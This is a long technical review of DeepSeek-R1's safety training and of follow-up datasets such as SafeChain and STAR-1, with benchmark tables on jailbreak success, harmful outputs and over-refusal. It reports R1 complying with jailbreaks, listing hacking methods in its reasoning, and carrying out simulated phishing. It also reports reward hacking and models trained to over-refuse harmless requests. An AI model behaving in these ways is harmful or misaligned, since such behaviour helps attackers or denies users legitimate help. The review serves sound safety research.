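The company first trained a preliminary model, R1-Zero, by applying GRPO directly to the base model with rewards for correct answers and proper formatting. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its traces were hard to read and mixed languages. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, describe the four stages that then produced R1:

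1. A "cold start" of SFT on thousands of long traces. Many came from R1-Zero, and DeepSeek kept the ones with correct answers and had V3 and human annotators make them more readable.
2. RL on reasoning problems with GRPO, with an added reward for keeping to one language.
3. SFT on about 800,000 examples, starting again from the base model. About 600,000 were reasoning traces from the stage 2 model, and the rest covered tasks such as writing, translation and factual questions.
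4. RL on a wider mix of prompts, with rewards for correct reasoning, helpfulness and harmlessness.

Stage 3 restarts from the base model, so anything learned in the first two stages could reach R1 only through the 800,000 examples. Three-quarters of these are mathematics and code. DeepSeek lists no safety category, although it reused some of V3's fine-tuning data, which may have contained refusals. R1 therefore probably had little training in refusing requests when it entered the final stage.

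### The safety reward

DeepSeek's RL data included 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 programming problems, 22,000 science questions, 15,000 logic questions and 66,000 general prompts. It also included 12,000 questions about harmlessness. DeepSeek doesn't say whether these are part of the 66,000, but they make up only about 8% of the prompts either way.

DeepSeek used two reward models to score responses to the general prompts, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. It trained each on model-written responses ranked for that quality. A helpfulness score alone could work against safety by favoring clear instructions for a crime over a refusal, since the judging prompt that DeepSeek published lists helpfulness, relevance and concision as criteria but not harm.

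*Challenges in Ensuring AI Safety in DeepSeek-R1 Models* (Parmar and Govindarajulu, 2025) reports that R1's harmlessness reward covered the reasoning steps as well as the final answer. Such a reward can penalize harmful details in the reasoning, but GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so training cannot target those details.

Scoring each step separately would avoid this, but DeepSeek had already tried that for reasoning, using process reward models, and abandoned it. It found steps hard to define and judge, and concluded that a learned process reward inevitably leads to reward hacking, where a model finds ways to score well without doing the task. The company trusted rewards most when a program or another model could check the output against a known answer, and safety questions have no such answer. Parmar and Govindarajulu argue that R1 did learn to satisfy the safety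 reward superficially, and recommend combining RL with SFT, but they give no measurements.

The final stage did not reduce R1's coding accuracy. On LiveCodeBench, a test of programming problems, accuracy rose during this stage from 81.4% to 83.5% on medium problems and from 33.2% to 34.4% on hard ones. The stage combined the safety reward with a reward for correct reasoning, which could have offset any harm from the safety reward, so the result does not show how the safety reward alone affects coding.

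### DeepSeek's own safety questions

For its safety report, DeepSeek wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 types of risk and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120. GPT-4o sorted the responses into three groups: unsafe answers, refusals, and safe answers that address the question while pointing out the risks. On a sample of responses, its labels matched those of human judges more than 95% of the time. DeepSeek then repeated the test with jailbreak instructions, drawn at random from a collection of 2,232, attached to the questions.

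All figures in the table are percentages. The safe answers are what remains after subtracting unsafe answers and refusals.

| Model | Unsafe | Refused | Safe answer | Unsafe under jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.2 | 5.6 | 69.2 | 85.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with filter | 8.5 | 27.3 | 64.2 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.6 | 8.1 | 74.3 | 36.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 with filter | 5.3 | 25.4 | 69.3 | 2.3 |
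| Qwen2.5 Instruct (72B) | 13.8 | 5.4 | 80.8 | 29.7 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 17.1 | 60.9 | 30.4 |
| o1 | 9.0 | 50.4 | 40.6 | 12.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7 | 3.6 | 85.7 | 26.2 |

In DeepSeek's own test, R1 without a filter gave more unsafe answers than any other model. It gave about 85 more than V3, a difference too large to put down to chance. The poor result is fairly credible because any bias in DeepSeek's testing should have favoured R1.

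The comparison with o1 and Claude is less reliable because DeepSeek tested these commercial models as their makers offer them, possibly with filters. DeepSeek suspects that a strict filter explains why o1 refused half the questions. V3 and Qwen2.5 are fairer comparisons because, like R1, they are open models that people can run without a filter. Qwen2.5 refused about as often as R1 but gave only slightly more than half as many unsafe answers.

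These refusal rates do not measure over-refusal, because all the questions touch on a risk and refusing some of them is reasonable. On AIR-Bench, o1's refusals would have counted in its favour, but DeepSeek prefers a safe answer to a refusal because the answer can warn the user.

DeepSeek's filter is separate from the model. It checks each user's message against a list of keywords. If a message matches, the service sends the conversation to V3 with eleven safety rules, and retracts the response if V3 finds a violation. The filter cut R1's unsafe answers from 25.2% to 8.5% but raised refusals by 21.7 percentage points, so it must also have blocked safe answers equal to at least 5% of all responses. Someone who downloads R1 does not get the filter, so the 25.2% rate applies to them.

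R1 did much worse on jailbreak prompts, giving unsafe answers to 85.9% of them and refusing only 1.9%, so its harmlessness training evidently did not carry over to these disguised requests. V3's unsafe rate also rose, but to less than half of R1's.

R1 comes closer to V3's safety score in other languages. DeepSeek translated its questions into 50 languages and gave five points for a safe answer, four for a refusal and none for an unsafe answer. R1 earned 74.2% of the possible points and V3 earned 75.3%. Under the same scoring, the original Chinese and English results work out to 73.7% for R1 and 80.8% for V3. V3 therefore lost most of its lead outside those two languages, while R1 scored about the same, even though all of its RL prompts were in Chinese or English.

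### HarmBench and copyright

DeepSeek also reported results on six public benchmarks. The unfiltered R1 scored within about two points of V3 on five of them. On the sixth, HarmBench, a set of harmful requests on subjects such as cybercrime, misinformation and copyrighted material, R1 scored 35.0 and V3 scored 67.0 (higher is safer).

DeepSeek attributes R1's low score to questions about intellectual property. For example, R1 fails to refuse a request for the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World". If such questions accounted for the whole gap between R1 and V3, R1 would be about as safe as V3 on more dangerous subjects.

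DeepSeek's other results make this unlikely. When the judge saw only R1's final answers, the HarmBench score rose from 35.0 to 58.0, closing 23 points of the 32-point gap between R1 and V3. Some of those 23 points may still involve copyright, since a model can write lyrics in its trace before refusing to include them in its answer, but even then the problem is largely in what R1 writes while reasoning.

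R1 also gave more unsafe answers than V3 to DeepSeek's own questions on subjects unrelated to copyright. On illegal and criminal behaviour, which includes violence, drugs, gambling and cybercrime, R1 gave unsafe answers 28.9% of the time and V3 17.3%. No other model in the comparison did worse than R1 here. DeepSeek's commentary nevertheless calls R1's handling of this category exceptionally good, which is true only of the filtered version, with an unsafe rate of 6.6%.

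### Independent tests of R1

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, compared R1 with V3 and OpenAI's o3-mini. They also tested Meta's Llama 3.3 chat model and R1-70B, the distilled model DeepSeek built from Llama 3.3. GPT-4o classified the responses. The cyberattack column covers requests for help with known attack techniques, and the code column covers requests to misuse a tool that runs programs.

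| Model | AIR-Bench, % safe | Cyberattacks, % safe | Code, % safe | Jailbreaks, % successful | Harmless XSTest prompts, % fully answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.8 | 14.6 | 82.2 | 84.6 | 98.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 51.6 | 7.4 | 49.6 | 73.9 | 96.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52.9 | 27.1 | 70.4 | 82.1 | 96.8 |
| R1-70B (distilled) | 46.0 | 22.3 | 43.2 | 74.6 | 94.8 |
| o3-mini | 70.1 | 80.9 | 95.4 | 56.6 | 92.8 |

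R1 was safer than V3 on the broad range of risks in AIR-Bench but much less safe in the two cybersecurity tests. It also resisted jailbreaks better than V3, the opposite of what DeepSeek found. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) tested later versions of both models and again found R1 more resistant. Jailbreaks succeeded on 39.6% of attempts against R1 and 66.7% against V3. On 120 undisguised harmful prompts, the two were almost equal, at 30.0% and 30.8%. Marjanović and colleagues, however, found that R1 was more prone than V3 to give harmful information and was good at writing jailbreaks that work on other models.

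The evidence therefore does not support a general claim that R1 is less safe than V3, because the result depends on the subject of the request and on the collection of jailbreaks. Even a consistent gap would not show whether the safety reward worked, because R1 and V3 differ in all their training after the shared base model. The reward may have made R1 much safer than it was after stage 3. Checking this would require safety tests on the last checkpoint before the final stage. DeepSeek tested that checkpoint on the coding problems, but its safety report covers only the finished model.

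Both DeepSeek models were clearly less safe than o3-mini. When Zhou and colleagues told the models to carry out a phishing attack on a simulated victim over several messages, o3-mini did so in 5% of conversations, while R1 and V3 did so in all of them. *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (2025), an early comparison, found ten times as many unsafe responses from R1 as from o3-mini. o3-mini over-refused only slightly more than R1, fully answering eight fewer of the 250 harmless XSTest prompts.

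The comparison with o3-mini shows that a reasoning model can be much safer than R1 with little more over-refusal. It does not show whether deliberative alignment, which OpenAI used for its o-series, explains the difference, or whether traces combined with a reward work better than a reward alone. DeepSeek and OpenAI used different base models and data, and the safeguards around o3-mini are not public.

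Safety rates also don't measure how much an unsafe answer helps the user, so a more capable model can do more harm at the same unsafe rate. Zhou and colleagues compared R1's and V3's answers to AIR-Bench questions that both had answered unsafely, scoring them with two reward models trained to predict helpfulness. R1's answers scored higher and tended to be more detailed and better organised. R1 also did better at phishing, averaging 2.89 out of 5 for persuasion and related skills, compared with V3's 2.17.

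### Harmful traces before safe answers

Zhou and colleagues also read R1's traces to see how it came to refuse or comply. Chat models usually refuse at once, whereas R1 refuses only if it considers safety in its trace and concludes that the request is unsafe. In jailbreak tests, R1 sometimes failed to consider safety at all. In other cases it noticed a danger but accepted the jailbreak's cover story or did what the user had asked anyway.

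A refusal can also come too late to keep harmful content out of the trace. When asked how to break into the United Nations' computer networks, R1 began its trace by going through possible approaches, including phishing emails and attacks through outside suppliers. It then noted that this was illegal and answered with a one-sentence refusal.

R1's traces were less safe than its answers in every test where Zhou and colleagues scored both. On AIR-Bench, 48.5% of traces and 51.6% of answers were safe. The gap was larger in the code test, at 38.9% and 49.6%. The judge marked some traces unsafe that contained only general information, such as one where R1 considered legitimate ways to paraphrase a text after a request to evade plagiarism checkers. Still, R1 had not learned to keep harmful details out of its reasoning, even if the harmlessness reward covered the whole output.

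These observations suggest a more direct remedy than a reward at the end of training. If R1 is more likely to refuse when its trace addresses safety, a developer could train it to address safety more often and earlier in the trace.

### The distilled models

DeepSeek also released six distilled models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. It made them by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on the 800,000 examples from stage 3, without RL. It expected RL to improve them considerably, but it wanted to demonstrate distillation and left RL to other researchers.

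The distilled models were therefore never trained with the harmlessness reward. It did not affect them indirectly either, because the reasoning traces in their training data came from the stage 2 model, which had not yet had any harmlessness training.

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *STAR-1*, measured the consequences by comparing five of the distilled models with the ordinary chat models of the same size and family. The safety rate is an average over StrongREJECT, WildJailbreak and two other sets of harmful prompts, with Llama Guard as the judge. The reasoning score is an average over five benchmarks, including AIME 2024, MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond.

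| Family and size | Safety rate: chat model | Safety rate: distilled | Reasoning: chat model | Reasoning: distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 81.6% | 35.8% | 16.1% | 44.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80.7% | 45.4% | 44.9% | 60.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.0% | 55.7% | 27.4% | 56.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 86.5% | 64.5% | 44.4% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 88.0% | 68.4% | 51.2% | 74.8% |

Distilled models of every size reasoned much better than the chat models but were much less safe. The safety gap shrank from 46 points for the smallest model to 20 for the largest. For the 7-billion-parameter models, the gap was much wider on plain harmful requests than on disguised ones. The chat model responded safely to 95.5% of StrongREJECT's plain requests and the distilled model to 36.1%. On WildJailbreak's disguised requests, the figures were 57.2% and 50.0%.

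Part of the gap exists because the chat models had safety training that the distilled models never had. Wang, Tu and colleagues describe the chat models as safety-trained versions of the models that DeepSeek started from. For these pairs, the gap therefore does not show that fine-tuning on reasoning traces removed an existing tendency to refuse.

R1-70B is better evidence of damage, because Zhou and colleagues compared it with the safety-trained Llama chat model it came from. Distillation lowered the safety rate from 52.9% to 46.0% on AIR-Bench and from 70.4% to 43.2% in the code test. They suggest that fine-tuning eroded some of Llama's safety training, which earlier research had found can happen unintentionally. However, R1-70B resisted jailbreaks somewhat better than Llama did. *OpenThoughts* (2025), a project that builds open training data for reasoning models, likewise found that SFT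 on reasoning made Qwen2.5 models less safe. These measurements contradict Parmar and Govindarajulu, who state that distillation preserves harmlessness.

The distilled models seldom refuse harmless requests. *OpenThoughts* found that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen version refused only 2.4% of the harmless requests in XSTest. A successful fix would have to teach such a model to refuse plainly harmful requests without making it refuse many more harmless ones or lose the reasoning ability it gained from R1's traces.

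## Early 2025: a thousand reasoning traces that cite a policy

In early 2025, two groups of researchers tried to make DeepSeek's distilled models safer using only fine-tuning on reasoning traces. The SafeChain dataset, from February, has 40,000 examples and improved safety only moderately. STAR-1, from April, has 1,000 examples whose traces cite a written policy, as in deliberative alignment. Fine-tuning on STAR-1 made the distilled models safer than ordinary chat models of the same size, but it made them refuse roughly a third of the harmless requests in XSTest.

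### SafeChain

For *SafeChain*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) took 50,000 prompts from the WildJailbreak collection, which is also the source of the benchmark of that name. Half of the prompts were harmful and half harmless, and half of each kind were phrased as jailbreaks. R1-70B, the largest distilled model, wrote five responses to every prompt. They kept a prompt only if Llama Guard judged all five responses safe, then picked one of the five at random. About 40,000 prompts remained, of which 22,112 (55%) were harmless.

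Nobody showed R1-70B a policy or told it to think about safety, so the traces reflect only the safety behaviour it already had. The five-out-of-five rule also favours easy prompts. If R1-70B responds safely to a prompt with probability $p$, the rule keeps that prompt with probability $p^5$, which is 0.77 for $p = 0.95$ but only 0.03 for $p = 0.5$. SafeChain therefore has few examples of requests that R1-70B often handled badly.

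For comparison, the researchers made a second dataset that paired the same 40,000 prompts with answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, without traces. They fine-tuned two distilled models on each dataset. All figures in the table are percentages, and the last three columns are accuracy scores.

| Model | Training data | StrongREJECT, safe | WildJailbreak, safe | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
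| Qwen 7B | None | 36.4 | 49.6 | 83.4 | 40.0 | 39.3 |
| Qwen 7B | GPT-3.5 answers | 95.2 | 96.8 | 79.4 | 33.3 | 14.5 |
| Qwen 7B | SafeChain | 53.4 | 61.2 | 83.6 | 33.3 | 39.6 |
| Llama 8B | None | 46.6 | 48.8 | 86.6 | 16.7 | 40.4 |
| Llama 8B | GPT-3.5 answers | 98.1 | 97.2 | 70.0 | 16.7 | 17.4 |
| Llama 8B | SafeChain | 62.3 | 62.8 | 83.2 | 43.3 | 40.5 |

Training on the GPT-3.5 answers made both models very safe but cut their LiveCodeBench scores by more than half. Training on SafeChain preserved their coding ability but raised their safety scores by only 12 to 17 points. The Llama model's improvement on AIME, from 5 problems solved to 13, is unlikely to be due to safety training. Jiang and colleagues ran the test once per model, and the starting score was probably low by chance, since the STAR-1 study measured 33.3% for the same model.

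The same paper showed that the distilled models could already refuse. Inserting an empty trace, which forced the 7-billion-parameter model to answer at once, raised its safety rate from 36.4% to 99.7% on StrongREJECT and from 49.6% to 89.2% on WildJailbreak. Some of this gain may come only from the shorter outputs, which contain less text for Llama Guard to flag. Still, the result suggests that the model had a tendency to refuse and that its reasoning overrode it. Skipping the trace is not a general solution, because it gives up the reasoning that the model was built to do.

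SafeChain and STAR-1 both use Llama Guard as the judge. Jiang and colleagues chose it after comparing four automated judges with human labels on 272 responses from reasoning models. It agreed with the humans 88.2% of the time, compared with 70.2% for phrase matching.

### How STAR-1 was built

Other researchers had recently improved models' mathematical reasoning with only about a thousand well-chosen examples, and Wang, Tu and colleagues expected the same approach to work for safety.

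They began with 529,816 prompts from 18 public sources, some written by people and some by language models. About 84% came from WildJailbreak and BeaverTails, another large safety dataset. The researchers removed prompts that shared long runs of words with another prompt, used much the same vocabulary or had nearly the same meaning. They also removed prompts that closely resembled their test questions, which left 40,961 prompts.

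They then sorted harmful requests into eight categories: harassment and hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm, crime, misinformation, privacy, and intellectual property. They wrote a short policy for each category, with an objective and three rules, drawing on the usage rules of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. Under the violence policy, for example, the model must refuse to help with violent acts, may give historical and factual information, and must not glorify violence. Under the self-harm policy, the model's refusal must also include compassion and helpline numbers.

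GPT-4o assigned each prompt to one or more categories. Wang and colleagues left out prompts that fit none of them, including harmless requests and borderline ones, such as political topics that countries treat differently. They wanted only requests that nearly everyone would consider harmful.

DeepSeek-R1 then wrote a trace and an answer for each prompt, with the relevant policies in its context. It was instructed to treat the policies as its own memory, quote the rules that applied, ignore the others, and decide whether to refuse, comply or give a safe partial answer. The training examples omit the policy text, so a student model has to learn it, as in deliberative alignment. In one example, a user wants to find out where witnesses live in order to threaten them. In the trace, DeepSeek-R1 cites the first section of the harassment policy, notes that the user's intent is clear, and concludes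 that it should refuse.

The teacher is a different model from the students, unlike in OpenAI's method. But the students had learned to reason from the traces of an earlier version of R1, so the style was familiar to them. Jia and colleagues later found that STAR-1 did little for a model from IBM's Granite family, perhaps because the style was less familiar to that model.

Finally, GPT-4o rated each trace and answer from 0 to 10 on three criteria: safety, use of the relevant policy rules, and soundness of the reasoning. Only 2,368 examples, about 6%, got full marks on all three.

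To cut these to 1,000 without letting a few sources or categories dominate, the researchers gave each example $x$ a discard score. Let $p_s(x)$ be the share of the remaining examples that come from the same source as $x$, and $p_c(x)$ the share in the same category. The score multiplies the two shares:

$$d(x) = p_s(x)\,p_c(x)$$

The score equals this product only if the source is at least as common as the average source and the category is at least as common as the average category. Otherwise the score is 0.

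An example whose source supplies 20% of the data and whose category makes up 25% gets a score of $0.20 \times 0.25 = 0.05$. An example in the same category from a source that supplies 2% gets a score of 0, because 2% is below the average share, which is about 5.6% with 18 sources. Wang and colleagues call the score a probability, but they use it to rank examples. They remove the example with the highest score, recompute the shares and repeat until 1,000 examples remain.

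The resulting set is more balanced than the original pool, but it isn't uniform because some categories had few examples with full marks. Training ran for five passes through the data, or 40 updates. For the 8-billion-parameter model, this took 45 minutes on eight graphics cards.

### Results on the distilled models

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned five of DeepSeek's distilled models on STAR-1. The safety score is again the average over StrongREJECT, WildJailbreak and two other sets of harmful prompts, and the reasoning score is the average over five benchmarks.

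| Distilled model | Safety before | Safety after | Reasoning before | Reasoning after | Change in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 35.8% | 90.3% | 44.2% | 43.0% | −1.2 |
| Qwen 7B | 45.4% | 93.3% | 60.4% | 57.4% | −3.0 |
| Llama 8B | 55.7% | 94.6% | 56.3% | 55.2% | −1.1 |
| Qwen 14B | 64.5% | 95.6% | 70.2% | 68.8% | −1.4 |
| Qwen 32B | 68.4% | 96.1% | 74.8% | 76.1% | +1.3 |

Safety scores rose by 40 points on average, and each model finished 8 to 13 points above the chat model of the same size and family. The smallest model gained the most, having started with the lowest score.

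The paper reports an average loss of 1.1 points in reasoning performance. The results range from a 3.0-point loss to a 1.3-point gain, and without the largest model the average loss is 1.7 points.

Much of this variation could be noise, because Wang and colleagues ran each test once and gave AIME, a 30-problem exam, the same weight as MMLU-Pro, which has 12,102 questions. The 7-billion-parameter model's loss comes from two more wrong answers on AIME, nine on GPQA Diamond and nine on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks. The 32-billion-parameter model also solved two fewer AIME problems, but it did better on GPQA Diamond and HumanEval. On MMLU-Pro, four of the five models improved slightly after training and the smallest lost 1.3 points.

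In a later test in *ThinkSafe* (2026), STAR-1 lowered the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's average reasoning accuracy from 67.7% to 64.5%, and SafeChain lowered it to 64.1%. STAR-1's drop of about three points is nearly three times what Wang and colleagues measured for the same model, but the two tests used different sets of benchmarks.

The safety figures also need some caution, because WildJailbreak supplied about half of the original pool of prompts and one of the four test sets. The researchers removed near-duplicates, but the remaining training prompts may still use the same jailbreak tactics as the test. This overlap cannot explain the whole gain, because SafeChain took all its prompts from WildJailbreak and did much worse on that test. STAR-1 also draws on AttaQ, which Wang and colleagues did not screen against as a test set, so later AttaQ scores for models trained on STAR-1 may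 be too high.

The 7-billion-parameter model became safer than its teacher, R1. Jiang and colleagues had rated R1 safe on 84.7% of StrongREJECT prompts and 62.8% of WildJailbreak prompts, and the small model reached 99.0% and 87.6% after training on STAR-1. These scores come from two studies, but they are fairly comparable because both studies used Llama Guard and got almost the same scores for the small model before training. R1 wrote its traces with a policy in view, and GPT-4o threw out most of them, so the student learned from R1's most careful traces. The safety reward was only a small part of R1's training, so the comparison is weak evidence of what safety RL can achieve.

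### Over-refusal and an attempt to repair it

Because all of STAR-1's prompts are harmful, a model can fit the data well by refusing almost everything. Wang and colleagues saw signs of this on XSTest. They gave a model one point for a full answer to a harmless question and half a point for a partial refusal. Two of the models, apparently the 7- and 8-billion-parameter ones, averaged 68.9% of the possible points.

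To repair this, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each of the 1,000 harmful prompts as a harmless one with similar wording. A question about breaking into a house might become one about breaking into a locked Excel spreadsheet. DeepSeek-R1 wrote traces and answers for the new prompts. GPT-4o then graded these for safety, reasoning and willingness to help, and 915 got full marks. The researchers trained the two models again on STAR-1 plus 100, 500 or all 915 of these examples.

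The additional examples raised the XSTest score from 68.9% to 78.1% and lowered the safety rate from 94.0% to 90.3%. The share of unsafe responses therefore grew by more than half, from 6.0% to 9.7%. Average reasoning accuracy rose slightly, from 56.3% to 57.2%. Even with the additional examples, the models missed over a fifth of the possible points on XSTest.

An independent test also showed that the original dataset causes a lot of over-refusal. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) found that the 7-billion-parameter model refused 1.6% of XSTest's harmless prompts before training on STAR-1 and 36.4% after.

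SafeChain has the opposite weakness. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) found that models trained on it refused fewer harmless prompts than before but gained little protection against harmful ones. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) also found less over-refusal with SafeChain than with STAR-1, and attributed this to the models' tendency to try to solve whatever the user asks, harmful or not.

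UCSC-VLAA, the University of California, Santa Cruz group behind STAR-1, released the 1,000 examples, the larger pool of 41,000, the 915 harmless examples and all five fine-tuned models. This made STAR-1 a convenient baseline for later studies, though they do not all use the same version. *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026), for example, combines the harmful and harmless examples into a set of about 2,000.

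### What made STAR-1 more effective than SafeChain

Wang and colleagues attribute STAR-1's results to its policy-based reasoning and strict filter. To test this, they trained the two smallest Qwen models on SafeChain, on a random 1,000 of its examples, and on a "medium" version of STAR-1. The medium version also has 1,000 examples, but their average score is 7.7 out of 10.

| Training data | 1.5B: safety | 1.5B: reasoning | 7B: safety | 7B: reasoning |
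|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8% | 44.2% | 45.4% | 60.4% |
| SafeChain, 1,000 examples | 66.1% | 41.3% | 67.1% | 60.6% |
| SafeChain, 40,000 examples | 71.3% | 40.0% | 70.6% | 59.7% |
| STAR-1, medium scores | 76.0% | 41.6% | 83.9% | 57.7% |
| STAR-1, full marks | 90.3% | 43.0% | 93.3% | 57.4% |

Using 40 times as much SafeChain data raised safety by only 5.2 points for the smaller model and 3.5 for the larger one. STAR-1 beat the full SafeChain dataset by 20.9 points on average. Wang and colleagues describe the two datasets' average reasoning scores, 50.2% and 49.9%, as comparable, but STAR-1 preserved more of the smaller model's reasoning, while SafeChain preserved more of the larger model's.

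The effect of the filter is the easiest to isolate, because both versions of STAR-1 come from the same pool of prompts, policies and traces. The version limited to examples with full marks scored 11.9 points higher on safety, on average, than the other. It is less clear which defects the filter needs to remove, since an example could lose marks for harmful content, poor reasoning or citing the wrong rules.

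The medium version still beat the SafeChain sample of the same size by 13.4 points. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that reasoning that cites a policy helps. But the two datasets also differ in the model that wrote the traces, the variety of the prompts, how the examples were filtered and the share of harmless requests. A random sample of 1,000 SafeChain examples includes only about 450 harmful prompts.

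The harmless requests probably explain little of the gap. The full SafeChain dataset has nearly 18,000 harmful prompts, far more than STAR-1, and still produced less safe models. In the over-refusal experiment, STAR-1 also stayed above 90% when harmless examples made up almost half of the data.

Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, provide better evidence on what the traces need to contain. They combined 200 harmful questions with 20 jailbreak templates and collected several kinds of responses. For each kind, they trained four reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on 1,000 safe responses and 100 harmless XSTest examples. They tested the models with 50 new harmful questions, asked directly and through the PAP and PAIR attacks, and used 150 other XSTest prompts to measure over-refusal. The table averages their results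 over the four models.

| Traces in the training data | Attack success rate | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 58.8% | 2.0% |
| By DeepSeek-R1, without safety instructions | 40.8% | 1.9% |
| By DeepSeek-R1, told to consider safety | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| By DeepSeek-R1, told to refuse at once and not waver | 5.7% | 7.5% |
| Short traces by GPT-4o | 6.8% | 6.9% |
| GPT-4o working through a list of eight kinds of harm | 4.2% | 9.4% |
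| No traces, one fixed refusal | 31.5% | 4.8% |

The traces that R1 wrote without safety instructions are the closest match to SafeChain's, and they too helped only moderately. Telling R1 to consider safety made the biggest difference. Many of the uninstructed traces rejected the harmful request but hesitated over a harmless-looking part of the jailbreak, such as a request to play a character. Safety filters missed these hesitant traces because nothing in them is harmful. In a smaller experiment with the 7-billion-parameter model, removing them along with the other flawed traces reduced the attack success rate from 45% to 21%, while removing only the other flawed traces did not help.

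None of these datasets contains quotations from a written policy, although the list of eight harms resembles a short policy. A model can therefore become much safer without learning to cite rules. The choice of teacher also seems to matter less than its instructions, since GPT-4o's short traces worked about as well as R1's best ones.

SafeChain's main weakness was thus probably that nobody asked R1-70B to think about safety. STAR-1 did include such an instruction, and then filtered out weak reasoning. Citing a policy may also help, for example by improving judgement in borderline cases, but neither study compared otherwise identical traces with and without citations.

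### Training without the traces

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the traces were necessary by deleting them from STAR-1 and training three distilled reasoning models and three ordinary chat models on the prompts and answers alone. The figures are average safety rates.

| Model | Before training | STAR-1 | STAR-1 without traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 35.8% | 90.3% | 54.1% |
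| Distilled Qwen 7B | 45.4% | 93.3% | 79.2% |
| Distilled Llama 8B | 55.7% | 94.6% | 89.5% |
| Qwen 1.5B chat model | 81.6% | 94.1% | 94.9% |
| Qwen 7B chat model | 80.7% | 93.8% | 97.5% |
| Llama 8B chat model | 85.0% | 91.4% | 97.7% |

Without the traces, the reasoning models were 18.5 points less safe on average. Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models need safety data with explicit reasoning. However, the smallest model accounts for most of the difference, and the gap was only 5.1 points for the Llama model. They also suggest that larger models need the traces less, but they did not run this test on the two largest distilled models, and the Llama model's smaller gap could be due to its model family rather than its size.

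The chat models did better without the traces, gaining 14.3 points on average instead of 10.7. Wang and colleagues think an unfamiliar style of reasoning may disrupt the safety behavior these models already have. Wang and colleagues did not report over-refusal for either version, so some of the 97.7% may reflect indiscriminate refusal, which Jin and colleagues observed when they trained Deepthought-8B on bare refusals.

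In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, removing the traces did more damage. Attacks on the distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model succeeded 63.3% of the time both before and after training on a fixed refusal. Each training example was an empty trace followed by the same refusal sentence. If the model still writes a trace when tested, no training example covers that case, so it may fall back on its old behaviour.

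Training on bare refusals also damaged the reasoning of some larger models. The distilled 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH-500 dropped from 92.2% to 52.2%, and Qwen3-14B's score on LiveCodeBench from 63.9% to 25.9%. When the training data included traces of any kind, neither score fell by more than five points.

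## Spring 2025: what trace fine-tuning costs in reasoning accuracy

SafeChain and STAR-1 both reported little loss of reasoning ability. Another paper, published between them in March 2025, reported average losses of 7 to 31 points and concluded that the trade-off between safety and reasoning seemed unavoidable. In April, RealSafe-R1 claimed to avoid the trade-off. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the studies' data, training intensity and measures of reasoning.

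### The safety tax

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started from s1.1-32B, a reasoning model that other researchers had made by fine-tuning a Qwen chat model on about a thousand traces from DeepSeek-R1. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned it further, separately, on two safety datasets of 1,000 harmful requests each. One was a sample from SafeChain, which has long reasoning traces. The other was their own dataset, DirectRefusal, in which every trace is the sentence "I should not answer this question!" and every answer is a refusal.

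Training ran for five passes and updated all the model's parameters. The harmful score in the table is the share of 1,000 BeaverTails prompts for which a classifier labeled the model's answer harmful. The other columns show accuracy.

| Model | Harmful score | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | MATH-500 | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B chat model | 16.7% | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% |
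| s1.1-32B | 60.4% | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% |
| s1.1-32B + DirectRefusal | 0.8% | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% |
| s1.1-32B + SafeChain | 30.8% | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse at reasoning than the chat model it came from. It solved 214 fewer of the 500 MATH-500 problems, which is far too many to be noise. SafeChain halved the harmful score and lowered accuracy by 7.1 points. The SafeChain model solved only three fewer problems on AIME, but its scores fell on all three benchmarks.

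Huang and colleagues named this loss the safety tax, and the term is still in use. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines it as the drop in reasoning performance relative to the model before safety training, or zero if there is no drop.

The researchers repeated the GPQA Diamond test with two other reasoning models built from the same Qwen model. DirectRefusal lowered the accuracy of DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model by 15.2 points, but SafeChain lowered it by only 1.0, or two questions. The researchers suggest that SafeChain did less damage because its traces came from another R1 model and so resembled this model's own. However, SafeChain also improved the model's safety only slightly, lowering its harmful score from 50.7% to 42.1%. The third model, LIMO-32B, lost 8.1 points with SafeChain and became no safer.

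### RealSafe-R1 and familiar training text

In *RealSafe-R1*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) argue that a mismatch in style causes the loss of reasoning accuracy. Most older safety datasets pair a harmful request with a short refusal, which looks nothing like the output of a reasoning model. The researchers therefore had DeepSeek-R1 write the training traces for its distilled models, which had learned to reason from R1-style text.

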